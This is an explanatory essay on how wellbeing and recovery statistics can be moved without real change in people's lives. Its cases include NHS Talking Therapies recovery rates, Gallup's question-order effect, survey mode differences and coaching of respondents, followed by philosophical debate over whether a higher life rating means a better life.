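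A patient can also be wrongly counted as recovered when every recorded score is accurate. For social anxiety, the recovery calculation is supposed to use a dedicated questionnaire, the Social Phobia Inventory, in place of the GAD-7, but it falls back on the GAD-7 if that score is missing. NHS England warns that people with disabling social anxiety can score near or below the cutoffs on both standard questionnaires. Suppose a patient finishes with 7 on the PHQ-9, 6 on the GAD-7 and 30 on the Social Phobia Inventory, where 19 or more counts as a clinical case. The patient counts as still ill if all three scores are on file, but as recovered if the therapist leaves out the third.

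Repeating a questionnaire can raise the number of apparent recoveries for a similar reason. A patient who isn't getting better might have a score that varies around 11, with a 30% chance of being 9 or below and counting as a recovery on any one questionnaire. If the therapist can give the questionnaire up to five times and stop at the first good score, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The chance would be lower if the patient repeated it within one afternoon, because people remember their recent answers. The figure is more realistic for five weekly sessions, when the therapist can discharge the patient the first time the score drops below the cutoff.

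NHS England's manual lists practices that may improve a metric without benefiting patients, including discharging people as soon as they reach the recovery threshold and refocusing a service on milder cases. This warning doesn't show how often services do these things, but someone has probably at least considered them.

The 41% is about 267 of the 650 respondents. Neither Cotton's article nor the association's account includes a response rate or a description of how she recruited them, and workers with a complaint had more reason to answer a survey by an outspoken critic of the programme. The programme has trained and deployed more than 10,000 therapists and practitioners since 2008, so the 267 could be a small disgruntled minority or a fair sample of a common experience. Several of them could also have been describing the same manager.

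The question was also broad. Cotton told the conference that the manipulation could involve recovery rates, attendance or redone assessments, only some of which affect the share of patients who recover. People who were asked to alter a record may also not have done so. I would not use the 41% figure to estimate anything about patients' scores.

The accounts still deserve attention because they are specific and, under the rules, a therapist would gain from each practice in just the way they describe. *Slaves to the machine*, an article from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), reports interviews with 15 IAPT counsellors, all of whom spoke of exhaustion and pressure. Gillian Proctor, who led the research, said clients had to become "compliant clients to make the numbers work". We can't tell from 15 interviews how common that is either.

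Claire Murdoch, then the NHS's national mental health director, replied that "patients' views on the service" are recorded outside treatment sessions, when the therapist is not present (Dalton, 2021, *NHS mental health therapists pressurised to exaggerate success rates, expert claims*). She added that therapists with concerns about data collection should report them to their professional body.

Taken literally, this answers a different accusation, because patients give their views on the service in a separate, confidential experience questionnaire, while the recovery rate is calculated from symptom scores. The association's press release had caused some of the confusion by describing the coached questionnaires as ones about the service. NHS England recommends that patients fill in the symptom questionnaires before the session, preferably online, but allows that a clinician may sometimes want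 them done during it. Filling in a form at home does make coaching harder, and having someone else present can affect survey answers in general. But a therapist can still ask for the form again, leave one out or complete it for a patient who has gone.

### The patients outside the percentage

A recovery rate of about 50% does not mean that half the people who ask for help recover. The calculation is

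recovery rate = recoveries ÷ (finished courses − patients not at caseness at the start)

and a "finished course" means at least two treatment sessions before discharge. In December 2025, 140,267 referrals ended for one reason or another, according to NHS England. Only 50,951 of them had finished a course. Another 2,381 drop out of the calculation because those patients weren't clinical cases to begin with, which leaves 48,570.

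The proportion hardly varies. It was 36.2% of ended referrals in June 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance June 2026* (2026).

Many of the 140,267 people never had treatment. Some needed a different service, some had one appointment and good advice, and some may have felt better before their turn came. Dividing the recoveries by all 140,267 gives 17%, but that isn't the true recovery rate because it counts these untreated people as if therapy had failed them.

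In PoliticsHome's *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs*, Cotton argued that leaving out people who start therapy and then give up makes the service look better than it is. This is right about patients who leave after one session but wrong about those who leave later. Someone who quits after two treatment sessions is still counted, using their last available score, and if there is no final score the NHS counts them as not recovered. This strict rule prevents a service from raising its recovery rate by losing the forms of patients who didn't recover, but it also gives staff a motive to fill in a form for a patient who has stopped coming.

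In 2021–22, patients waited an average of 21 days for their first treatment appointment and another 50 days for the second, PoliticsHome reported, which gave them plenty of time to drop out after one session. If those who drop out during the second wait are less likely to recover than those who stay, the wait raises the recovery rate.

People who leave therapy early are probably less likely to recover. In the service with 7,064 patients, 57.5% of those who attended more than three-quarters of the sessions they were offered recovered, compared with 14.8% of those who attended a quarter or fewer. Some of that gap must exist because people stop coming when therapy isn't helping. For example, if 10,000 early leavers were added to the December 2025 figures and 15% of them had recovered, the national rate would fall from 48.6% to 42.9%.

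Staff also have some say over whether a short stay is counted. A first appointment counts towards the two sessions if they code it as "assessment and treatment", but not if they code it as "assessment". Suppose a patient has that appointment and one therapy session, then leaves still depressed. They count as not recovered if the appointment was coded as "assessment and treatment", but are left out of the recovery rate if it was coded as "assessment". Under the manual, each service must write its own criteria for choosing between the codes. I know of no evidence that services have used the codes to raise their recovery rates, and they have a reason not to, because the NHS also sets targets for the number of courses they deliver.

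The rate also excludes anything that happens after discharge. PoliticsHome found several NHS trusts that did not carry out follow-ups, and Paul Atkinson, a psychotherapist, claimed that results after six months would be "pretty awful". Without follow-ups, neither he nor the NHS can show whether he is right. The therapist who complained about the missing questionnaire said that patients often came back within weeks. Since the statistics count referrals, a person who recovers, relapses and recovers again can appear as two recoveries.

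### A harder target to nudge

For years the national target was for 50% of eligible patients to recover. In April 2024 NHS England replaced it with targets for reliable recovery and reliable improvement.

In December 2025, 23,613 of the 48,570 eligible patients (48.6%) recovered, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance December 2025* (2026). Of those, 22,262 recovered reliably, or 45.8% of eligible patients. The other 1,351 finished below the cutoffs without meeting the test for reliable improvement, nearly always because neither score had fallen far enough. There were 1,279 such patients in May 2026, based on figures in NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance May 2026* (2026).

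Failing the test doesn't make these 1,351 cases suspicious. A patient who goes from 10 to 5 on the PHQ-9 may well be much happier, and fails only because a 5-point change could be measurement error. The 22,262 cases could still include false scores, since a therapist who fills in a form for an absent patient can write down any number and could easily choose a low one.

The gap is small because the extra test affects only people who start near the cutoff. A patient judged on depression alone has to finish with a score of 9 or below, and that score has to be at least 6 points lower than at the start. Someone who starts at 10 therefore has to finish at 4 or below, and someone who starts at 12 has to finish at 6 or below. For anyone who starts at 15 or above, reaching 9 already means a drop of at least 6 points, so the extra test makes no difference.

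So the new target blocks the easiest way to raise the count, which was to take on patients who had only just qualified and lower their scores by a point or two. It also gives services some credit for severe patients, because the fall from 21 to 11 doesn't count towards reliable recovery but counts in full towards the target for reliable improvement.

Most of the other methods still work. A therapist can leave out the awkward questionnaire, try again next week, or discharge the patient on a good day. Patients who leave after one session are still not counted. Unlike the old target, the new one also rewards exaggerating the symptoms of a patient who is already a case, because a higher first score makes any later fall look bigger. A patient who should have started at 13 and finishes at 9 doesn't count as reliably recovered, but would with a first score of 15.

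NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework* also raises the targets, from 51% for reliable recovery and 69% for reliable improvement in 2026–27 to 53% and 71% by 2028–29. The May 2026 statistics give the targets as 50% and 68%. In June 2026 services achieved 48.1% and 68.5%, according to NHS England (2026). To reach 51% that month, they would have needed about 1,600 more reliable recoveries among 55,518 patients.

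Some of those recoveries could come from patients whose scores have fallen from 16 to 10, a reliable improvement that leaves them one point short of recovery. More therapy might lower their scores further. A patient might also lose the last point by answering "several days" for bad nights they would otherwise have rated as more frequent, because they are grateful and expect the session to be their last.

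## How far can a survey's design or setting move borderline answers?

In 2008, a few questions at the start of an interview lowered the share of Americans whom Gallup counted as thriving by nearly four percentage points. Polling interviewers have less opportunity and reason to influence answers than a therapist who sees a patient every week and wants a better score, because they usually talk to a stranger once, for a few minutes, and gain nothing from a higher answer. Gallup went on asking everyone questions of this kind until 2009.

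### Where the number comes from

Most people don't have a rating of their life ready when an interviewer calls. Tourangeau and Rasinski divide the process of answering an attitude question into four steps. The person works out what the question means, recalls some relevant facts and feelings, combines them into a judgment, and fits that judgment to the available answers.

The wording of a life-rating question affects how people interpret its scale. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 1,581 British adults one of five versions of the question and asked what the top of the scale meant to them. With the original ladder, 17.3% of the words in their answers were about power or money. Without the ladder image and the words "bottom" and "top", the figure was less than half that. Fewer than a third of the people who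 saw the original ladder said they would want to be at 10, even though 10 stands for the best possible life for them.

Earlier questions affect the second step. Someone rating their life could think about their health, marriage, job or savings, but in a few seconds on the phone they will think of only some of these, and the previous question may affect which. *Question order sensitivity of subjective well being measures* reports a correlation between life satisfaction and self-rated health of 0.31 when the life question came first and 0.64 when the health question did (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This need not change the average, because healthy people may rate their lives higher after thinking about their health while sick people rate theirs lower. A headcount could still change if one of those groups is more common near the cutoff.

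The last step is rounding. Suppose someone feels their life is about a 6.4, so they answer 6. If a cue makes it feel like a 6.6, they answer 7, although their view of their life has barely changed. The same cue wouldn't change the answer of someone who feels their life is exactly a 6.

### The questions Gallup asked first

On January 2, 2008, Gallup began phoning 1,000 Americans a day. It was an election year, so interviewers asked political questions, such as which party people identified with and whom they would vote for, immediately before the ladder. From January 6, 2009, Gallup dropped the political questions for a random half of each night's sample. Because the split was random, a consistent difference between the halves had to come from the political questions.

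People who heard the political questions rated their current lives about 0.6 of a step lower. In *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, the Princeton economist Angus Deaton compared this with the effect of losing a job, which is only slightly larger. A questionnaire can lower the average more than a recession does, because everyone in the sample answers it and only a minority of people lose their jobs. Deaton calculated that three-quarters of the population would have had to lose their jobs to lower the average by as much.

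The effect also badly distorted the record of wellbeing during the financial crisis. The biggest jump in Gallup's ladder average between 2008 and 2010 came on April 6, 2009. Deaton found nothing in that day's news likely to explain it. The stories included an earthquake in Italy, a US defence budget and a country music award. Based on the usual relationship between income and life evaluation, a jump that large would require income per person to more than double.

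The questionnaire had changed that day. Between the political questions and the ladder question, interviewers now asked, "Are you satisfied or dissatisfied with your personal life today?" The gap between the two halves fell from 0.6 of a step to less than 0.1, a reduction that the World Happiness Report (2013) put at over 80%. In August Gallup cut the political questions to one, about the president, and the remaining gap disappeared.

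The 2008 figures still needed correcting, because everyone interviewed that year had heard the political questions. Gallup and Deaton used two questions from later in the interview, about people's standard of living, which predict ladder answers well. They measured how answers to these questions related to ladder answers among people in 2009 who had heard no political questions, then used that relationship to estimate what each person in 2008 would have answered without them. When Gallup tested the method on people from 2009 and 2010 whose real answers it knew, the estimates were close, particularly for monthly averages.

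The average rating of current life in 2008 rose from 6.5 to 6.8. The labels changed as follows:

| Category in 2008 | Original | Re-estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Thriving | 45.1% | 48.9% |
| Struggling | 50.6% | 46.8% |
| Suffering | 4.3% | 4.4% |

The rise in thriving is equivalent to almost 9 million American adults. A shift of 0.3 across a single cutoff with many answers close to it could have added about 6 points. But thriving also requires a rating of 8 or more for life in five years, and the average answer to that question did not change.

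The suffering share hardly moved for two reasons. Few Americans were near that cutoff, since only about one in 23 counted as suffering. And a person has to answer 4 or less on both questions to be in the group, so political questions that lowered someone's rating of their life today from 5 to 4 didn't put them in it if they still rated their future above 4. If the correction had only raised people's answers, the suffering share could not have gone up, so the extra 0.1 points presumably come from errors in the estimates.

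The correction may still be too small, since 0.3 is only half of the gap in the randomised comparison. Deaton found that the political questions also affected the standard-of-living answers, even with about 16 questions in between. People who were asked the political questions were 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living. Estimates based on those answers will be too low unless someone corrects for this effect as well. Deaton made a second adjustment for it, and Gallup also used the split-sample results in its model, so the effect may not explain the whole difference.

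Gallup wrote that the broad trends had not changed, because 2008 was still the worst year it had measured. Deaton drew a stronger conclusion. In the original figures, Americans had more than recovered by spring 2009, while unemployment was still rising. In the corrected figures, they had not returned to their January 2008 level by the end of 2010, so anyone using the original figures to judge the recovery would have got it wrong. Both claims can be true, because Gallup compared whole years and Deaton compared the end of the period with a month before the worst of the crisis.

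### Who moved, and why

An average shift of 0.6 can combine different shifts in different groups. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that a question about the direction of the United States lowered people's life ratings only if they disapproved of the direction. African Americans rated their lives higher after a question about President Obama's performance. The political questions also raised older people's ratings relative to younger people's, and changed which groups appeared to have better lives.

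A questionnaire can therefore stay the same while its bias changes. If interviewers always ask about the government first, life ratings could fall when the government becomes unpopular, even among people whose own lives haven't changed.

Gallup's explanation, that politics put people in a more negative frame of mind, is probably incomplete, because passing moods seem to have little effect on life ratings. In a famous 1983 study, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people were more satisfied with their lives when interviewers phoned on sunny days than on rainy ones, but in 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no reliable effect of the weather in answers from more than a million Americans. In 2017 Stevie Yap and colleagues ran nine tests of whether mood changes life ratings and found mostly small effects or none. In Gallup's data, Americans report more happiness and less stress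 at weekends, but Deaton found that their ladder answers were practically the same every day of the week.

More likely, the political questions changed what people were thinking about when they judged their lives. Someone who has just said the country is on the wrong track may give the country's direction more weight than they would have a minute earlier.

The effect of question order can be much smaller than the best-known example suggests. In a passage reprinted in *Grist for Arnold's Mill*, Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which students said how happy they were with life and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was about zero when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi pooled experiments on question order in 2005 and found that the effect was usually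 far weaker.

The political effect has held up better. Stone, Walentynowicz and colleagues (2022) found it again in an online sample of 4,500 people and in a nationally representative sample of 906. They also tested three ways to counteract it by refocusing people's attention. Only one worked in the first sample, and they could not confirm that result in the second. The second sample could have been too small to detect a partial improvement, but Gallup's success with one extra question may not carry over to other surveys.

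A question's position in the interview can affect answers even when politics isn't involved. *How happy are you?* describes a phone survey in Myanmar that randomly placed the happiness questions at the beginning or end of the interview. People who got them at the end were 7 percentage points more likely to count as happy, perhaps because they had warmed to the interviewer by then. A statistics office that moved the questions from the start to the end between two surveys would report a large improvement in national happiness.

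The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises national statistics offices, recommends asking about wellbeing near the start of a survey, ideally right after the questions that establish whether someone is eligible. Otherwise, the wellbeing questions should at least not directly follow questions that stir strong feelings or suggest social rank, such as those about income, politics, unemployment or crime. Questions about age and household make-up are safer to ask beforehand. The OECD also recommends briefly introducing the change of subject, and advises offices that change their questions to give the old and new versions to random halves of the sample.

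### Phone, doorstep and screen

People also give different answers depending on how they are surveyed, which researchers call a mode effect. In a large official British survey from 2011–12, average life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 was 7.80 among people who answered by phone and 7.30 among those who answered in person (Dolan and Kavetsos, 2015, *Happy Talk*).

Much of that half-point gap came from who answered. The phone respondents were almost ten years older on average, more often married and less than half as likely to be unemployed. After Dolan and Kavetsos adjusted for these and other differences, the gap was 0.26, about the same as the gap they found between people with a degree and people with no qualifications.

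Some of the 0.26 may still reflect differences between the people interviewed by phone and those interviewed face to face. First interviews were normally face to face, but interviewers could phone addresses with a readily available number, so the mode wasn't random. The survey also didn't record household income. Dolan and Kavetsos avoided one source of bias by using only first interviews, since people could later choose to switch to the phone and happier people might have done so more often.

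The usual explanation for mode effects is that people want to make a good impression on an interviewer. Dolan and Kavetsos cite three randomised health studies that fit this, in which people assigned to a phone interview reported better health or quality of life than those assigned to a postal questionnaire. The same explanation predicts that people will sound happiest face to face, and *Age Differences and Longitudinal Change in the Effects of Data Collection Mode* reports more positive answers in person than by phone. But Dolan and Kavetsos found the opposite, and the OECD agrees with them on life satisfaction, so wanting to make a good impression can't fully explain mode effects.

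The comparison with online surveys matters more now that many statistics offices have moved their surveys online. The Global Flourishing Study, a survey of more than 200,000 people, used both phone and online interviews in 15 of its first 22 countries and only online interviews in the other seven. Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui (2025), in *An Evaluation of Biases in Wellbeing Estimates*, found that phone interviews tended to produce higher wellbeing scores. They identified 23 earlier papers that used the data without accounting for this. Differences in how people were interviewed would therefore partly determine a ranking of the 22 countries.

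*A critique of eight country studies using the Global Flourishing Study* (Blanchflower, 2026) gives average ladder scores for five countries that used both phone and online interviews. In every age group under 85, the phone and online averages differ by 0.5 to 0.9 of a step. The method alone probably doesn't explain gaps this large. Poland supplied more than half of the phone interviews in the five countries, and the Philippines nearly half of the online ones, so the comparison is partly between Poles and Filipinos.

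Better evidence comes from comparing which answers differ between phone and online surveys. *The Mental Health of the Young in Asia and the Middle East* compares 40 outcomes from the same study. Young people report higher wellbeing than older people by phone, but lower wellbeing online. This reversal appears for feelings such as loneliness and anxiety but generally not for smoking, drinking, unemployment or bodily pain. If the phone surveys had reached healthier or better-off young people, some of those other answers should have reversed too. It seems more likely that young people are reluctant to tell an interviewer they are lonely. However, Blanchflower and Bryson (2026) caution in *Wellbeing, Youth and Survey Mode* that nobody randomised the survey method and that differences in who responds may play a part.

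Average life satisfaction in Flanders, in northern Belgium, fell after the government changed its survey method. Verlet and Callens (2025), in *Modes and Measurement of Subjective Well-Being in Flanders*, report that the average was a steady 7.6 in face-to-face surveys from 2008 to 2018. In 2021 the statistics office switched to online and paper questionnaires, and the average stayed around 7.3 in six surveys up to 2024.

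A sudden drop between two flat lines looks like a mode effect, but the pandemic also began between 2018 and 2021, so some or all of the drop could be real. Face-to-face interviews with a random part of the 2021 sample would have shown how much of it came from the new method. Those interviews would have been hard to arrange during a pandemic, but without them the Flemish government can't tell whether its citizens became less satisfied.

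The OECD once considered face-to-face interviews with printed answer cards the ideal method. It now accepts that most countries will mix methods to save money, and asks them to state which they used, keep the questions as similar as possible across methods, and collect enough data to estimate and publish how much the method affects answers. It says web surveys tend to produce lower scores than surveys with an interviewer, but the difference may be small.

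### Asking for top marks

In all of these cases, the people running the survey had no stake in the answers. But some surveys rate people who do have a stake and can talk to the respondents first, as therapists can with their patients.

The best-known British case involved the National Student Survey, which asks final-year students to rate their courses and feeds into university league tables. In 2008 a student at Kingston University recorded two psychology lecturers warning their class that employers would not want Kingston graduates if the university came bottom. One of them encouraged students who thought something deserved a 4 out of 5 to give it a 5, saying that students at other universities were doing the same.

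The advice about 4s and 5s would have helped only in a table that used average scores. The survey's usual headline figure was the percentage of students who agreed that they were satisfied, and both a 4 and a 5 counted as agreement. To raise that percentage, the lecturers would have had to persuade students who were about to answer 3 to answer 4 instead.

The university confirmed that the recording was genuine and called the incident isolated. The funding council for English universities removed the department's results from that year's survey, so no published score shows whether the talk worked. Universities may still encourage students to take part, but the survey's rules forbid them to influence the answers. Students can report staff who break the rules, and the regulator can withhold the results.

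American hospitals have a similar incentive. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, adjusts hospitals' payments partly according to a patient survey called HCAHPS. Only the best answers count, such as "always" for how often nurses listened carefully, or a 9 or 10 for the hospital overall. A hospital therefore gains a lot if a patient who would have given it an 8 gives it a 9 instead. The survey's guidelines forbid staff to ask for particular answers or hint at them, for example by wearing badges that repeat the wording of the top answer.

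Retailers and car dealers face fewer restrictions. Many companies use the Net Promoter Score, which asks customers how likely they are to recommend the company and counts a 9 or 10 as a success. Car salespeople often tell buyers that anything less than a perfect score counts as a failure. Fred Reichheld, who introduced the measure in 2003, has complained about employees who beg for high scores.

These cases show that organisations coach people and that regulators think coaching is worth forbidding, but they don't show how far it moves a score. An organisation that coaches has no reason to leave half its customers uncoached for comparison, and a regulator that catches one discards the results. Coaching could plausibly move scores more than a stray political question does, because the coach can name the answer they want. It could also backfire, as it did with the student who made the recording.

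Some requests for top marks also lead to better service. A nurse who asks a patient what would make their stay a 10 may learn that the room is too noisy and move them. Under the hospital survey's rules, the nurse should leave out the number and ask whether the patient needs anything.

### What a target would have to withstand

Gallup's correction gives a rough idea of how changes in answers translate into changes in a headcount. An average shift of 0.3 of a step was worth 3.8 points of thriving, or about 1.3 points for each tenth of a step. (Gallup rounded its averages, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 2 points.)

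At that rate, a government that promises to raise the thriving share by 3 points needs the average answer to rise by about a quarter of a step. The adjusted difference between phone and face-to-face interviews in Britain was that large, and the effect of Gallup's political questions was more than twice as large. A government could therefore keep its promise, even unintentionally, by changing how it interviews people.

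Whoever runs the survey could also produce an improvement by starting with a low measurement. If the first survey asks about politics and crime before the ladder question, and the next follows the OECD's advice and asks the ladder question first, the share of people counted as doing well will probably rise. The second survey would be more accurate, so the change would be easy to defend, but the rise would come from the question order rather than from better lives.

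The OECD warns that cutoffs can create "artificial data cliffs", and recommends checking that a change in the share matches the change in the whole distribution. This check would detect a programme that moved only people near the cutoff. It would not have detected Gallup's problem, because the political questions lowered both the average and the thriving share.

A change in the questionnaire normally raises the score only once. After the ladder question moves to the front of the interview, the score stays higher, but there is no reason to expect it to keep rising, so a target of improvement every year is harder to meet this way.

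Changing a questionnaire is also an inefficient way to raise a headcount, because it cannot single out the people near the cutoff. An average shift of 0.3 means 30 steps for every 100 people, but Gallup's correction added only about four people in every 100 to the thriving group. A coach who talks to people one at a time can find out who is hesitating between 6 and 7.

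## If someone is brought to rate their life higher, has the life improved?

A coach who gets someone to rate their life 7 instead of 6 may have done them no good. A doctor, a therapist or an honest friend can raise the rating in the same way, and sometimes they will have helped the person. To tell whether the person's life has improved, we need to know why the answer changed and what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well.

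Joan is an invented bus driver, aged 58, with a painful knee. In spring she tells Gallup that her life is a 6 and that she expects an 8 in five years, so Gallup counts her as struggling. In autumn she answers 7 and 8 and counts as thriving. Any of four things could explain the change:

- Her life got better. A surgeon replaced her knee, and she can walk to choir practice again.
- She judges the same life more kindly. Her knee still hurts, but she no longer thinks that leaving university at 20 ruined everything, and she gives more weight to the sons she raised.
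- She uses the scale differently. In spring she thought of a 10 as a life without a single bad day. She now thinks of it as a very good ordinary life, so the same opinion of her own life comes out a step higher.
- She says 7 while thinking 6, because the interviewer is friendly and she doesn't want to sound ungrateful.

The new scale and the polite answer are clearly reporting shifts, since neither Joan's life nor her opinion of it has changed. The new knee is not a reporting shift, because it changed her life. The kinder judgement is hard to classify, because her opinion of her life has changed but the rest of her life hasn't.

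### What the theories say about Joan

Philosophers usually recognise three kinds of theory about what makes a life go well, a classification that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) traces to Derek Parfit. Plant's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) examines a fourth kind, which is popular among social scientists.

| What wellbeing consists in | New knee | Kinder judgement |
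|---|---|---|
| Hedonism: a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience | Better, because she is in less pain | Better only if she also feels better |
| Desire theories: getting what you want | Better, because she wanted to walk without pain | Depends on which desires count |
| Life-satisfaction theories: judging that your life is going well | Better, because she thinks so | Better |
| Objective lists: goods such as knowledge, love and friendship, whatever you think of them | Better, because she sees her friends again | No better in itself |

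None of these theories counts the new scale or the polite answer as an improvement.

Whether Joan's kinder judgement is a gain under a desire theory depends on the version. One version counts only "global" desires, which are desires about one's life as a whole. Plant argues that this version is the same as the life-satisfaction theory, because the only way to judge how your life is going overall is to compare it with how you want it to go. If so, Joan's kinder judgement is a gain on both theories.

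Life-satisfaction theories are appealing because they let people decide for themselves what matters. Plant describes a painter who is poor, often rejected and miserable, but firmly believes that life as an accountant would be worse. A hedonist has to say that the painter would be better off as an accountant if that brought more happiness. Many people find it odd to insist that something would improve a person's life when that person, knowing the facts, denies it.

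But if people have the final say on how well their lives are going, they can apparently improve their lives just by deciding to. Plant calls this "automaximisation" and thinks it refutes the theory. Someone who decided that their life was going as well as possible would then have the best possible life. Governments could stop trying to make people healthier or richer and instead encourage them to think their lives are perfect. Plant rejects the theory but has decided to judge his own life as going maximally well in case it is true, since doing so takes little effort.

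A defender of the theory could reply that nobody can sincerely judge their life to be a 10 merely because a 10 would be convenient, just as nobody can decide to believe that it is raining. This is a fair reply if Joan is acting alone, but it works less well if someone else persuades her, because the persuader can give her reasons that she sincerely accepts.

People who reject the theory can still find life ratings useful. Plant points out that the ratings are cheap to collect and probably contain information about wellbeing on any theory, since the theories broadly agree on which lives are better. But the theories agree because things like health and friendship usually raise people's ratings along with their pleasure and their success in getting what they want. If a persuader raises the ratings directly, there is no reason to expect people to feel more pleasure or get more of what they want.

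### Can the theory exclude manipulation but keep therapy?

Wayne Sumner, a leading defender of life-satisfaction theories, counts satisfaction as wellbeing only if it is informed and autonomous. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008) sets out both conditions. People are well informed if learning more about the parts of their life that matter to them would not change how they rate it. The usual counterexample is a businessman who dies happy, unaware that his wife was unfaithful, his children were pretending to like him and his partner was robbing the firm. People are autonomous if their satisfaction does not come from influences such as coercion, indoctrination or exploitation.

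Suppose Joan reaches her kinder judgement after an old friend reminds her that she left university to look after her father. The reminder is true and matters to her, and she would still say 7 after hearing everything else. A therapist might also help her by asking what evidence she has that she wasted her life. The information condition allows both kinds of help. The 7 may even meet the condition better than the earlier 6, which could have been the less informed answer.

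Suppose a persuader lies to Joan, telling her that nearly everyone her age is lonelier than she is. The condition excludes this if the truth would bring her back to 6. It can also exclude a persuader who says only true things, such as one who talks about her sons' good jobs and avoids mentioning that they haven't phoned since June. Therapists select facts too, perhaps dwelling on good things that a depressed patient overlooks. The condition allows a persuader to select facts as long as Joan would keep her new rating after hearing the rest.

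Changing Joan's standards is a harder case than changing her beliefs. Someone might convince her, over many conversations, that gratitude is the highest virtue and complaining is vulgar. She then has no false belief to correct, and learning more about her life may make no difference. We have to decide this case by the autonomy condition, but Petersen notes that Sumner never says exactly what autonomy is. Sumner's examples include a "hopeless beggar" and a "dominated housewife", and he suspects that indoctrination or exploitation has lowered their standards. But good therapy can also lower standards, as when a perfectionist learns to accept decent work.

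One way to separate these cases is to tell Joan exactly how and why the other person changed her mind, and see whether she keeps the 7. This extends Sumner's information condition, since the motives of someone she trusts are facts about her life that may matter to her. A therapy patient normally knows the aim, has agreed to it and can argue back. Joan might feel differently about her 7 if she learned that her sympathetic new acquaintance worked for an office with a target for the number of people counted as thriving, and had picked her because she had rated her life a 6.

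This test would allow most therapy and catch a lot of manipulation, but it makes mistakes in both directions. Joan might go back to 6 out of annoyance even though the arguments were good. A thoroughly indoctrinated person might approve of the indoctrination.

Sumner's conditions have other problems. Plant argues that they would not stop a well-informed, independent person from simply deciding that their life is perfect. Petersen imagines a man who points a toy gun at you and counts to ten. You are terrified because you believe the gun is real. Since that belief is false, Sumner's theory apparently implies that your terror doesn't make you badly off at the time, which is hard to accept.

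Petersen also asks what happens when a person changes their mind about the past more than once. Joan might decide at 65 that she was fooling herself this autumn, then decide at 70 that she was right after all, and be well informed both times. Sumner does not say which verdict counts.

### When 6 and 7 are both reasonable

The philosopher Dan Haybron doubts that a life rating deserves this much authority, even when nobody has interfered with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that people care about many things and have no common unit for comparing them. Someone looking back on the ups and downs of their life may have no better reason to rate it a 4 than a 7. Their values may also not settle how good a life must be to count as satisfactory.

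A person might therefore be very satisfied with life after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion without being wrong either time. Haybron also describes a cancer patient who becomes more satisfied after his diagnosis because he now puts more emphasis on gratitude and fortitude, though he may still believe that he is worse off.

If Haybron is right, 6 and 7 could both be honest and reasonable ratings of Joan's life. Someone could then persuade her to choose the 7 without deceiving her or making her lie. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people in a survey answer 6, and that all of them could just as reasonably say 7. If they were all persuaded to switch, the share at 7 or above would rise by 20 percentage points, even though no answer was false and nobody's life had improved.

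Plant first replies that "satisfactory" is a distraction, because a life-satisfaction theory can ask how well a life is going rather than whether it is good enough. This helps Gallup, whose ladder question doesn't ask whether people are satisfied. Plant also replies that people who have authority over their own lives may weigh things however they like, so it doesn't matter if the result is arbitrary. That may save the theory, but it makes the statistic less useful. If 7 is the right answer only because Joan chose it, a higher thriving share may just mean that more people chose a higher number.

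### Content with too little

Amartya Sen, who showed the faults of the headcount as a measure of poverty, also distrusted measures based on how people feel. He argues that a hungry, ill and homeless person can still score high on happiness after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies", in a passage Ingrid Robeyns quotes in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Philosophers call this adaptation. People stop wanting what they cannot have, so their satisfaction no longer reflects how little they have.

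Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger and did not think of themselves as malnourished. After a government programme to raise their awareness, they began to wash more often, keep flies off their food and demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They became more discontented, but they told Nussbaum that the biggest change was "We are cleaner now".

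Nobody asked these women to rate their lives from 0 to 10. If they had rated their lives lower as they became discontented, a headcount of wellbeing would have fallen while their living conditions improved. A programme that taught them to accept dirty water could have raised the headcount.

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, replies that Nussbaum confuses preferring something with yearning for it. Someone prefers clean water if she would choose it when offered it and given the relevant information. On this view, the women preferred clean water all along and were badly off by their own standards. They needed information and better options, and there was nothing wrong with their values. Baber says the same about Jayamma, a brick kiln worker who did not protest when women earned less for heavier work. She had good reason to think she couldn't get a better job, so it was sensible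 not to waste energy on anger.

This is a good defence of the theory that people are better off when they get what they prefer, but it doesn't support using life ratings to measure wellbeing. If Baber is right, someone can be calm and uncomplaining but badly off, and a survey might record their calm without showing that they are badly off.

Baber also distinguishes improving a life from adjusting to it. Making peace with the pain in her knee is a real gain for Joan if no surgeon can help, because it spares her pointless frustration. But if an operation is available, persuading her to accept the pain is a poor substitute, and it harms her if she cancels the operation as a result. Gallup would record the same rise from 6 to 7 in both cases.

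None of this justifies dismissing high ratings from poor people. Robeyns cites the development researcher David Clark, who found only limited support for the adaptation argument. She also cites the philosopher Serene Khader, who warns that outsiders can mistake a lack of options, or a sensible trade-off, for a distorted preference.

### How researchers try to tell the cases apart

Health researchers face the same problem when patients rate themselves before and after treatment. When the meaning of a person's rating changes, they call it response shift. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* lists three forms. In recalibration, people change their internal standards, as Joan did when she changed what a 10 meant. In reprioritization, they change how much different parts of life matter, as Joan did when she gave more weight to raising her sons.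 In reconceptualization, they change their idea of what they are rating.

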